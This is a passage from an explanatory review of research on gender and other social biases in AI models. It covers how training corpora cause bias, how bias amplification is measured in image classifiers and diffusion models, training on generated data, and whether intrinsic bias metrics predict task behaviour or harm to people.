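A broad label can hide a difference in subject. Views in the pretraining data were mostly against an "open foreign policy", while the models' responses favored it. The researchers read the material and found that the voting-guide statements were mostly about the European Union, whereas the documents discussed subjects such as Guantanamo and the war in Ukraine. So the models may still have learned the views on the EU that appear in the pretraining data.

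The corpora also resemble one another, which is a larger problem for the causal claim. The stances in Dolma correlated at 0.99 with those in the Pile and in RefinedWeb, the corpus for Falcon 2. Dolma would therefore predict Pythia's stances almost as well as the Pile does, although Pythia was not trained on Dolma itself. The same objection applies to the image results, since other collections of web pictures have a similar mix of people to LAION. A close fit between a dataset and its model is good evidence that models resemble the web, but weaker evidence that the model's bias comes from that particular dataset. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation does not establish causality.

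*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines 15 political topics in C4, using a language model to label the text from the viewpoints of several invented personas. The text leaned left on social and cultural topics, including gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, and was fairly balanced on economic ones. The paper also compares the stances in the corpus with models' responses and tests the effect of fine-tuning. It concludes that political bias in web text can carry over into models.

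These results are compatible with the male skew in occupations. A corpus can contain opinion pieces in favor of gender equality while most of the engineers it mentions are men, and a model may learn both, so measuring one type of bias can't replace measuring the other.

### Different models from the same data

Comparing different models trained on the same text can show whether bias depends on more than dataset statistics. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduces pairs of models trained on identical data, in which one model learns to fill gaps in a sentence and the other learns to predict the next word. Both kinds of model had to choose a pronoun for sentences about people in various occupations, half stereotypically associated with women and half with men.

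Both the next-word models and the gap-filling models chose male pronouns too often, the next-word models slightly more so. The gap-filling models were much more likely to choose a gender-neutral pronoun. Larger models tended to choose female pronouns more often, though the trend was clear only in the next-word models and erratic in the gap-filling ones. All the models were trained on the same data, so the differences must come from the training task and the size of the model.

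Bias in medical models is also hard to predict. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) tested how readily models would prescribe opioids to different patients. Models trained on an 89-billion-token collection of healthcare text prescribed too readily for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and too reluctantly for elderly patients. Models trained on general web text had different patterns, which also varied with the model's design. The paper calls the patterns "often unpredictable".

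### Removing documents from a corpus

The most direct way to establish cause is to change the data and retrain the model. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, did this with 20 years of New York Times articles. They estimated how much each article contributed to the WEAT score for associating men with science and women with the arts, because retraining an embedding once for every article would have taken far too long.

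1. They trained a GloVe embedding on all the articles.
2. For each article, they subtracted its word pairs from GloVe's table of co-occurrences.
3. They calculated approximately how far the vectors of the WEAT words would move as a result, holding the rest of the embedding fixed.
4. They recalculated the WEAT score with the moved vectors. The change is the article's estimated contribution.

They then removed whole sets of articles, retrained the embedding, and compared the actual change in the score with the estimate. The estimated and actual changes were almost perfectly correlated, with an R-squared of at least 0.985 in every setup, although the method underestimated the largest changes. As a control, they also removed randomly chosen sets. Across the New York Times and a small version of Wikipedia, only 2 of 36 random sets made a significant difference, compared with 38 of 40 sets chosen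 by the method, which suggests that removing text does not in itself usually change the score significantly.

Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the direction of the association in GloVe. Removing 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the corpus, cut the score in a word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the team had chosen the articles for their effect on GloVe. The articles that strengthened the stereotype were mostly about male scientists and engineers, and included obituaries and a list of new members of an academy of sciences. Those that weakened it included interviews with female doctors and a piece on the barriers facing women in astronomy.

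This experiment shows that training text causes associations in embeddings. When Brunet and colleagues measured the same kind of association directly from a table of PMI values, the results accounted for 72.5% of the variance in the embedding's scores, close to the best figure for CLIP. But these simple counts were a poor guide to which documents most affected the score. In the Wikipedia corpus, removing the ten documents that the PMI method ranked highest reduced the score by 4%, while removing the ten chosen by the new method reduced it by 40%. Some of the most influential newspaper articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms for them, so an auditor who searched for the listed words would have missed these articles.

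Removing the articles reversed the sign of the score but left the newspaper's coverage of women in science much the same. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and the vectors of rare words change easily. Removing a few hundred well-chosen articles can therefore shift one or two of these vectors far enough to change the average.

### Swapping pronouns

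Language models are much larger than word embeddings, but researchers can still alter part of their training text. *Pythia* (2023) introduced the Pythia models partly for such experiments, and describes one that swapped gendered pronouns in the training data. The researchers measured the effect with two tests, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. WinoBias uses sentences that link a pronoun to a stereotyped job. An invented example is "The mechanic called the customer because ___ had finished the repair". The model chooses between "he" and "she", and its score is the share of sentences in which it picks the stereotypical pronoun, so 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs gives the model two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyped than the other. The swap did not greatly reduce the models' accuracy on a general language test.

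*Rewriting History* (2025) repeats the experiment on a newer family of models, partway through pretraining. The researchers swapped pronouns only in documents that mention stereotyped professions. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. The difference shrank in both model sizes tested, for both typically male and typically female jobs. The model with a billion parameters had more bias overall than the other, and its bias fell more. The paper presents this as confirmation of the Pythia result.

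Even when dataset statistics correlate with a model's skew, something other than the text could be causing it. These experiments largely rule that out for pronouns and jobs, because changing the text changed the bias. The results are also consistent with OpenAI's comparison of two image generators, described in the previous section, in which filtering the training images changed how often the model produced images of women as chief executives.

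The experiments test the link between dataset statistics and model bias where it should be strongest, since both the change and the measurement concern pronouns near occupations. Changing "he" to "she" leaves the rest of the sentence as it was, including the hobbies and adjectives that writers tend to give to men. The model might stop predicting "he" for mechanics and still describe female mechanics in stereotyped ways. There is also no comparable experiment among these for race, where a writer's choice of names, places and dialect can matter as much as any single word.

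### Small corrections after pretraining

Developers who can't afford to repeat pretraining can train an existing model a little further on altered text. *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023) tests this using a small number of examples with gendered phrases masked. Masking randomly chosen phrases gave a lower stereotype score on the StereoSet benchmark than any other method compared. On CrowS-Pairs, it did better than three of the other methods but slightly worse than a fourth.

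In one example, the original model filled the gaps in "___ is very caring and kind but not good at what ___ does" with "she". After the extra training, it used "he". This changed the default answer, but a model that always answered "he" would be no more balanced than before. Still, the trial suggests that a little text late in training can alter associations learned from a very large corpus. This would help explain why the OLMo models changed so much after post-training. It also means that an auditor predicting what a model will do can't weigh each dataset by its size alone.

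## Whether models amplify the bias in their data

A model can weaken a skew in its training data, reproduce it or exaggerate it. Researchers call it bias amplification when the skew in the output is larger than the comparable skew in the data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models amplify bias rather than just reflect it, so cleaner data alone won't be enough. That claim depends on which skew in the data counts as comparable. In the most detailed test on image generation, most of the apparent amplification came from a poor comparison.

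### The 2017 formula

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. The cook was a man in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but the classifier labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of its predictions on new pictures.

To measure this across many activities, they calculated each gender's share of an activity's pictures, once in the training data and once in the predictions. They kept the pairs in which a gender had more than an equal share of the training pictures, which with two genders means more than half. Then they averaged the change:

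amplification = sum over the kept pairs of (share in predictions − share in training data) ÷ number of activities

Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the model's predictions, so cooking adds 17 percentage points to the total amplification. Amplification averaged 5 points over all 212 activities and 7.2 points over those that were at least 70% male or female in the training data, although fewer than half of all the activities showed any amplification.

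### The directional formula

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that this formula can get the direction of a bias wrong because it ignores how common each group is. In MS-COCO, one of the datasets Zhao and colleagues used, men appear in about 71% of all the pictures but only 56% of those with ovens, so ovens are associated with women. The formula instead classes ovens as associated with men, because men appear in more than half of the oven pictures. When the classifier exaggerated the association with women, the formula therefore showed a reduction in bias.

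Their own formula starts with how often the model predicts an activity for a group, compared with how often that group really does it:

change = P(model predicts cooking | woman) − P(cooking | woman)

The change keeps its sign if the group and the activity appear together more often than they would by chance, and switches sign if they appear together less often. The score is the average of these signed changes over all pairs. In this invented example, adapted from one of theirs, the model always identifies gender correctly.

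| | Really cooking | Not cooking | Model predicts cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 men | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 women | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Women are twice as likely as men to be cooking, and the model exaggerates this by predicting that all the women cook and none of the men do. Men make up 30 of the 50 cooks, so the 2017 formula treats cooking as a male activity. Their share falls from 0.6 to 0, giving a score of −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias. The directional formula gives a score of +0.33. The cooking rate for women rises by 0.33, and the 0.33 fall in the rate for men also counts as +0.33 because men and cooking have a negative association.

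A second version of the formula swaps the two conditions, to test whether the activity affects the gender that a model predicts. Using both versions helps to show which predictions are at fault. Men's share of pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions because the classifier too often labelled people beside keyboards as men. It detected keyboards in men's pictures less often than it should have, so excess keyboard detections don't explain the rise.

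The classifier also labelled 75.6% of people as men overall, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its threshold to remove this excess, average amplification measured with the 2017 formula fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Much of the original finding was therefore due to the choice of threshold, which can be changed without retraining the model.

The version that tests a group's effect on a prediction also suits decisions about people. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses it for automated marking of work by students learning English. In this setting, a model amplifies bias if it wrongly gives high scores mostly to other students and wrongly withholds them mostly from the learners.

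These formulas work best when there is a correct answer, such as whether a picture shows an oven. A prompt like "The ___ went on a walk" has no correct answer, so the tester has to choose a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky measured how strongly one language model linked pronouns to occupations. The same output had an amplification score of +0.137 compared with equal shares, +0.037 compared with Wikipedia and −0.125 compared with American employment figures.

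### How a well-fitted model can exaggerate

A model trained to match its data can end up more skewed than the data, partly because programs often pick the most likely answer. Suppose two-thirds of the cooks in a dataset are women, and a new picture is too blurred to show the cook's gender. Always guessing "woman" is right 67% of the time, while guessing "woman" for a random two-thirds of such pictures is right only 56% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore label every blurred cook a woman. Amplification grows when gender is easier to recognise than what the model is supposed to identify, because gender then becomes a useful clue. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, Hall and colleagues found that amplification occurs mainly in this situation.

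Language models usually choose words at random according to their probabilities, but lowering a setting called temperature can make likely words even more likely. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "he" has a probability of 70% and "she" 30%, "he" appears 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 77% at 0.7, 84% at 0.5 and every time near zero. Such settings made little difference in the OLMo tests by Thaler and colleagues, but a shift of a few percentage points would have been small compared with the differences between occupations.

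Image generators have a similar setting, called guidance. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction with prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A higher w makes the picture fit the prompt more closely. If men are more common among lawyers in the data than among other people, part of the difference between the two predictions is maleness, and guidance exaggerates that too. In an idealised calculation, guidance multiplies each group's share among lawyers by (share among lawyers ÷ share among everyone) to the power w, then rescales the shares to total 100%. If men are 70% of lawyers and 50% of everyone, a w of 1 raises their share of the generated lawyers to 84%. If men are instead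 80% of everyone, the same w lowers it to 58%. Guidance therefore exaggerates a group's association with the prompt, even when that group is a minority of the pictures that match the prompt.

*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of guidance strength and the number of steps on models that were already trained. In one dataset of faces, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The generated faces followed this pattern less strictly than the data with low guidance and few steps, and more strictly with high guidance. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, although picture quality stopped improving well before the highest number of steps. Roos and colleagues suggest that using few steps introduces small numerical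 errors, which allow rarer kinds of picture to appear. Because the same trained model can amplify or reduce a bias depending on its settings, a study should report them.

The remaining cause is the prompt. A prompt like "a photo of an engineer" leaves out almost everything a real caption might mention, so the model fills in the rest from what it learned about equally vague captions.

### Stable Diffusion and 62 occupations

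Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested how much of the amplification this last cause could explain. For each of 62 occupations, they used the WIMBD search tool to find captions in the English part of LAION-5B that mention it, and took a random sample of 500. They then generated 500 images with each of four prompts:

- A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]
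- A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]
- A photo of a/an [occupation] smiling
- A photo of a/an [occupation] at work

They kept images with a single face and used CLIP to classify gender, dropping cases in which it was less than 90% confident. In a check on 200 images, CLIP agreed with the majority of seven human annotators 98% of the time. The amplification for each occupation was

|women's share of generated images − 50| − |women's share of training images − 50|

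with both shares in per cent. The result is positive if the generated images are further from an even split. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average was 12.57 percentage points.

Seshadri and colleagues found that 59.5% of the captions stated the person's gender, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name, while the prompts never did. Writers were more likely to state gender when it was unexpected. Captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. This is the habit of marking described earlier, so captions that leave gender out are more likely to come with a picture of a man.

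The paper illustrates the effect with simplified numbers for engineers. Women make up 25% of all the training images of engineers, 40% of those whose captions mention gender, and 10% of those whose captions don't. Women also make up 10% of the engineers the model generates. This exactly matches the training images whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender, but it looks like amplification when compared with all the training images. In the paper's full results, women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample and between 0% and 2.6% of the generated ones, so the real match was probably much less exact.

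The measured rates for mechanics show how large the effect can be. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample, so 1,000 pictures of mechanics would include 176 women and 824 men. Removing the pictures whose captions state gender would leave about 56 women and 577 men, reducing women's share to 9%.

Seshadri and colleagues corrected the comparison by dropping captions that state gender and, separately, by using text embeddings to select the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. A random sample of captions mentioning "president" described the heads of companies and a basketball team's president of operations, while the closest matches were mostly about American presidents, whom the model also tended to draw.

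| Training images used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions with the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both corrections | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Together the corrections removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. In a further test with the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification in version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points. This drop is partly expected, because a caption such as "female mechanic" specifies the gender. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

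### What survives the correction

The remaining amplification varies with the prompt. After both corrections, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which is not significantly different from zero, but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Small changes in wording also had large effects on the share of women within individual occupations. Women made up 9.4% of the attorneys in portrait photos and 65.1% of the attorneys "at work". An average over four prompts is therefore weak evidence about the model in general.

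Some of the remainder may come from outside LAION, because Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI trained on its own data. The similarity search could also introduce bias, because its embeddings may link occupations to gender.

A less obvious problem is that Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations that switched from mostly male in the training images to mostly female in the generated ones, or the reverse. With the "face" prompt, 14 of the 62 occupations switched. Women were 30.2% of surgeons in the training images and 82.5% in the generated ones, while for supervisors their share fell from 65.2% to 18.3%. The published average for this prompt, 10.24 points before any correction, covers only the other 48 occupations.

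Including the 14 excluded occupations lowers the average across all 62 to about 1 point if every move against the original skew counts as negative, but raises it slightly, to 10.8, if only the distance from an even split matters. The model's output was clearly more lopsided than its data. However, most people would take amplification to mean that the model pushed each occupation further in the direction it already leaned, and it did not do this reliably. The exclusions also make the table's rows harder to compare, because an occupation can drop out of the average or return to it when the training images change.

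The uncorrected comparison is the relevant one for people who see only the output. If a magazine replaces its stock photographs of engineers with generated ones, women's share of the pictures could fall from about a fifth to almost nothing, and readers will see the same pages whether the model or the captions caused the drop.

The right fix depends on the cause. If the model distorts what it learned, the developer should look at training and sampling. If it has correctly learned that "engineer" without further detail usually means a man, the developer could rewrite the captions to resemble real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. Balancing the images may not be enough. *Position* notes that giving women the desired share of the training data does not produce that share in the output, and that no existing training method does.

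### The same objection for text

Comparisons of text corpora with language models have the same weakness. Thaler and colleagues concluded that the base version of OLMo amplified the shortage of women in Dolma. But they compared the model's completions of openings that gave no hint of gender with all Dolma sentences about an occupation, including any that contain "female plumber" or the plumber's name. Part of the difference could therefore come from the wording. A fairer test would use only passages in Dolma where the occupation comes before any sign of gender, and compare what follows with the model's completions.

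*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) makes the stronger claim that most of a medical language model's bias originates in the model rather than in its training corpus. It reports a 65.6% rate of contradiction between the model and the corpus, rising to 80% for Black patients. The claim is hard to accept without a matched comparison, since the fill-in-the-blank test sentences may differ from anything in a clinical note. ClinicalBERT also builds on a model trained on general text, so an association missing from the clinical notes could have come from that text. Amplification also requires the data to lean the same way as the model, so a contradiction does not count as amplification.

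### Training on generated data

Even slight amplification could matter if models learn from each other's output. The danger depends heavily on how much human-made material remains in the training data. Suppose women make up 30% of the pictures of some occupation, and each model draws them a tenth less often than they appear in its training data. If every new model learns only from the previous one's pictures, women's share falls to 17.7% after five rounds. If half of each training set still consists of the original photographs, women's share of the training data never falls below about 27%.

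Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested such a loop in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, using a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, they had it write new biographies and trained it on those. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies. In another, it wrote new ones after seeing three examples. They also compared training the same model further in each round with starting afresh each time on the latest model's text.

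After each round, the model had to choose between two occupations, such as nurse and physician, for the person described in a real biography. The researchers calculated the gap between its accuracy for men and for women in each occupation, then combined the gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

| Training | Gap after human text | Largest gap in later rounds | Gap at the end |
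|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Same model, continued biographies | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, new biographies | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Fresh start, continued biographies | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Fresh start, new biographies | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in all four versions with generated text but not in the control, which is good evidence that the generated text caused the growth. Nurses showed one of the clearest changes. In the version with the largest gap, the model went from recognising female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses to 43 points more often.

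The size of the effect is less certain, because results for some professions changed sharply between rounds. For fashion models, accuracy in the same version was 21 points higher for women in the fourth round and 24 points higher for men in the fifth. The gap that shrank back to 13.5 may have done so because the model became worse for everyone. By then, its score on a general knowledge test had dropped to 24.6%, about what random guessing would achieve.

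This experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether women became rarer in the generated biographies. In the versions that continued real biographies, the opening words often gave the person's gender, which would have kept the share of women fairly stable.

The evidence from images is more reassuring. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced between 20% and 100% of the pictures in two captioned datasets with pictures from Stable Diffusion, and trained new models on the results. Some biases by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone increased and others decreased, with no consistent trend. Chen and colleagues suggest that the original pictures may already have had much the same biases as the generated ones, and that the blurred faces Stable Diffusion often produced may have kept the new models from learning much about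 the people pictured.

A simpler reason may be that Chen and colleagues generated each picture from the original's caption, and Stable Diffusion amplifies gender skew least when its prompts are training captions. People who post generated pictures online may use much vaguer prompts. The experiment also covered only one round of replacement. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) added generated pictures repeatedly when training image classifiers, mostly on simple datasets such as coloured digits. The change in bias depended on the dataset, the type of classifier and the quality of the generator.

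Generated text could even push some skews the other way, since the OLMo assistants wrote about women more often than their base models did.

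## Whether bias measures predict harm to people

A model can learn a skewed association from its data, or even exaggerate it, without harming anyone. Researchers have closely studied whether such associations affect what a model does on a task, and they disagree about the results. There is less evidence on whether that behaviour harms people, and little of it comes from studies that start with a training corpus.

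WEAT is an intrinsic measure, computed from a model's embeddings, whereas an extrinsic measure describes how a model behaves on a task. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, illustrate the difference with a program that filters job applications. If the program picks qualified men more often than qualified women, it harms the women who miss out on interviews. If its embeddings place men's names nearer than women's names to words about careers, the consequences are unclear. Yet a third of the papers they reviewed on reducing gender bias reported only intrinsic measures.

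### Testing WEAT against real tasks

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) used hundreds of trained models to test whether WEAT scores predict bias on a task.

1. They trained embeddings on Wikipedia or on tweets, using either word2vec or fastText, which builds each word's numbers partly from pieces of its spelling.
2. They made more biased and less biased versions of each embedding. One method removed sentences that fit or contradicted a stereotype from the training text. The other moved pairs of words, such as "she" and "housekeeper", closer together or farther apart in the finished embedding.
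3. They calculated a WEAT score for each version, built a task system on it, and measured the system's performance gap between groups. They used precision, the share of the system's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases it finds.
4. They correlated the WEAT scores with the gaps.

One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution) in the WinoBias sentences about stereotyped jobs. The others were to detect hate speech in English tweets aimed at women or men, and in Spanish tweets aimed at women or migrants.

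| Task | Correlation between WEAT and the performance gap |
|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall. For recall, positive after editing the embedding and negative after editing the text |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | Never positive. Moderate and negative for precision with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Positive only for recall, with fastText and edited text |

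Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to judge whether a model has become less biased. The difference in precision between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women also depended on the embedding method. Before the researchers altered any bias, English hate-speech detectors built on fastText were 10 points more precise for tweets aimed at men, while those built on word2vec were 4 points less precise for those tweets.

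A missing correlation may mean that the measures are too unreliable to reveal a real link, that they are reliable but concern different biases, or that the associations do not really affect the task. The existing Spanish version of WEAT shows how easily a measure can fail. Nearly all its nouns for science and for the arts were grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender lie closer together in an embedding, so the team had to write new lists before testing.

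### Matching the word lists to the task

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that intrinsic and extrinsic metrics measured different biases. For example, one standard WEAT test compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias concerns jobs such as physician and secretary. They took new word lists from the task datasets and repeated the English experiment with 45 versions of each embedding. The table shows the range of rank correlations across the two embedding methods and several performance measures.

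| Task | Standard WEAT lists | Lists matched to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

For coreference, this result strongly favours the explanation that the earlier measures were mismatched. But Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists to alter the embeddings. In the matched condition they moved job words directly, whereas in the standard condition they moved words for careers, school subjects and the family. Part of the improvement may therefore come from what they altered rather than from how they measured it. The deliberate changes also produced embeddings with a wide range of bias, and WEAT might rank ordinary embeddings less well. A WEAT score of zero does not guarantee fair behaviour either, since systems built on embeddings with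 that score still had an F1 score about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences than on counter-stereotyped ones.

Matching the lists barely helped with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a coreference system links a job to a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures, while a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. The result favours the view that word associations have little direct effect on hate speech detection. The result is weaker evidence for race, because the tweets that sounded African American were identified by a classifier, and its errors would make any real correlation look weaker.

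### Results that depend on the test data

Orgad and Belinkov found a similar problem in a newer kind of model. An earlier study by Orgad and others had used "compression", an intrinsic measure of how easily a program can extract gender from a model's internal representations. Across models trained to predict people's occupations from their biographies, compression accounted for much of the variation in one measure of task bias (R-squared 0.567) when both measures used the biographies. When Orgad and Belinkov calculated compression on WinoBias sentences instead, R-squared fell to 0.025. The task was the same, so the change must come from the data used for the intrinsic measure. They conclude that this data should closely resemble the task.

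Extrinsic measures can be just as fragile. Orgad and Belinkov correlated each occupation's precision gap between women and men with women's share of its training biographies. For the same model, the correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 90% of male nurses. In a test set with 10,000 women and 10,000 men in other jobs, it mistakes 2% of the women and 1% of the men for nurses.

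- With 900 female and 100 male nurses, precision is 80% for women and 47% for men.
- With 100 of each, precision is 31% for women and 47% for men.

A researcher would report opposite biases in the two cases.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) found further signs that bias measures are unreliable. Many measures for language models such as BERT were incompatible with one another, and their results depended heavily on the sentence templates, word lists and method of extracting embeddings.

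### Bias before and after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on labelled examples of a particular task, and a bias in the original model may not persist afterwards. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with the language model RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The second was to identify toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, where the researchers checked whether the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned any of 50 identity terms.

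Before any intervention, the pretrained model's bias correlated with the fine-tuned model's bias, at 0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for comments. The researchers then altered the pretrained model by adding random noise, applying a debiasing algorithm or skipping pretraining entirely. The biography classifier's bias hardly changed. However strongly they applied the debiasing algorithm, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly when the pronoun was "he" as when it was "she". Its gender gaps for each occupation were also nearly the same with and without pretraining, with a correlation of 0.93.

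The likely reason is that web biographies and pretraining text contain the same cultural patterns, so the model can learn the bias from either. In a regression, a 10% rise in the prevalence of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in women's recognition rate relative to men's. A large change in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. For this task, the results suggest that the pretrained association had little effect of its own.

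Pretraining had a larger effect on bias when the task was detecting toxic comments. After the researchers removed every comment that mentioned the identity terms from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model kept most of its bias. A model without pretraining did not, though it was also much less accurate. The pretrained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Balancing the biographies by gender also did little to reduce bias, so developers can't remove a bias just by correcting the counts in their fine-tuning data.

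In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) studied seven pretrained models and versions of them debiased by three methods. Intrinsic and extrinsic bias measures correlated only weakly, and the debiased models relearned social biases during fine-tuning, from both the examples and their labels.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more encouraging result. Fine-tuning a model with an objective that reduces bias can also reduce its bias on a new task, even after the final layer is replaced and the model is fine-tuned again without further precautions. Steed and colleagues consider this finding compatible with theirs, because in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model had learned in pretraining. However, the experiments all concern classifiers. When people use a general assistant directly, there is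 no later fine-tuning on their task that could replace its associations.

### People who use a word and people it names

A model can associate a group with something bad and still work as well for its members as for other people. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, show this with an imaginary country whose people come from the north, east, west and south. Each group uses another group's name as an insult. Southerners, for example, use "northern" this way, and northerners never use the word.

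Suppose southerners use the word "northern" mostly in complaints, and northerners don't use it at all. A program trained on their messages to rate sentiment will learn that the word is negative. If a developer removes that association, the program will misread complaints written by southerners and be no more accurate for northerners. Removing a negative association from a group's name improves the program's accuracy for that group only if its members use the name more often than other people do, or differently.

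Cabello and colleagues argue that bias measures often don't predict harm to people. In one study they cite, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman. Correcting a model's associations with those names would affect its performance for the fans rather than for the stars. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, because the people who use them belong to the group the words refer to.

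This argument also limits what we can conclude from the hate-speech results. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured performance on tweets about women and men, not on tweets by them. Both matter, but a performance gap on one kind of tweet doesn't necessarily mean there is a gap on the other.

The thought experiment shows that association and performance can be independent. Cabello and colleagues tested whether they are independent in practice by comparing 13 language models. They used three intrinsic measures of gender bias and two measures of whether a model's predictions of missing words matched women's guesses as well as men's. They report no correlation, but give only the sign of each coefficient. Of the six correlations calculated from their published scores, five are between −0.15 and 0.19, and the sixth is 0.61. With so few models, there could be a moderate correlation despite the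 five low values, and the high value could be due to chance, so the data add little support to the claim of independence.

### Stereotypes in stories by recent models

Researchers don't need intrinsic measures when they can examine what a model writes. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 recent models in 10 languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income level, and a situation, such as a job interview. The model chose everything else. Three language models then extracted the character's profile from each story, including education, job and family situation.

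The researchers looked for attributes that occurred together at least twice as often as expected (a pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of 0.69 or more). They found 1,580 such associations after correcting for the number of tests. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether the associations reinforced harmful stereotypes, and counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

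Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with around 200 benign ones. All 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish characters to finance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Yet recent models score almost perfectly on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for bias. A single story about a Jewish banker looks harmless, so the pattern is visible only across many stories.

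About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so an audit in English alone would miss many of them. Instructing a model not to use stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking it for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models share stereotypes because they share pretraining data and alignment methods. They did not compare the stories with a corpus, so this is a guess. The ratings are opinions about harm, and all the raters were in Britain, even for stereotypes that appeared only in Hindi or Arabic. If Blodgett and colleagues are right that demeaning a group is wrong in itself, some of these stories are already harmful. Finding out whether the stories change anyone's beliefs or prospects requires an experiment with readers.

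### Image searches and beliefs about jobs

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, ran an experiment with search results. They recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom finished the task. Participants used Google to find and upload descriptions. One group searched for images of 22 occupations and another for news text about them, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. After each search, participants rated the gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male.

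The researchers compared the strength of these associations on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring direction. It was 0.06 higher in the image group than in the text and control groups, which barely differed from each other. The effect was much larger for some jobs. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 after reading text and −0.62 after seeing images.

Participants also took an Implicit Association Test, which measured how strongly they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger bias than the control group, and the difference remained three days later. The image group did not differ significantly from the text group in the test right after the task. The researchers call these results suggestive.

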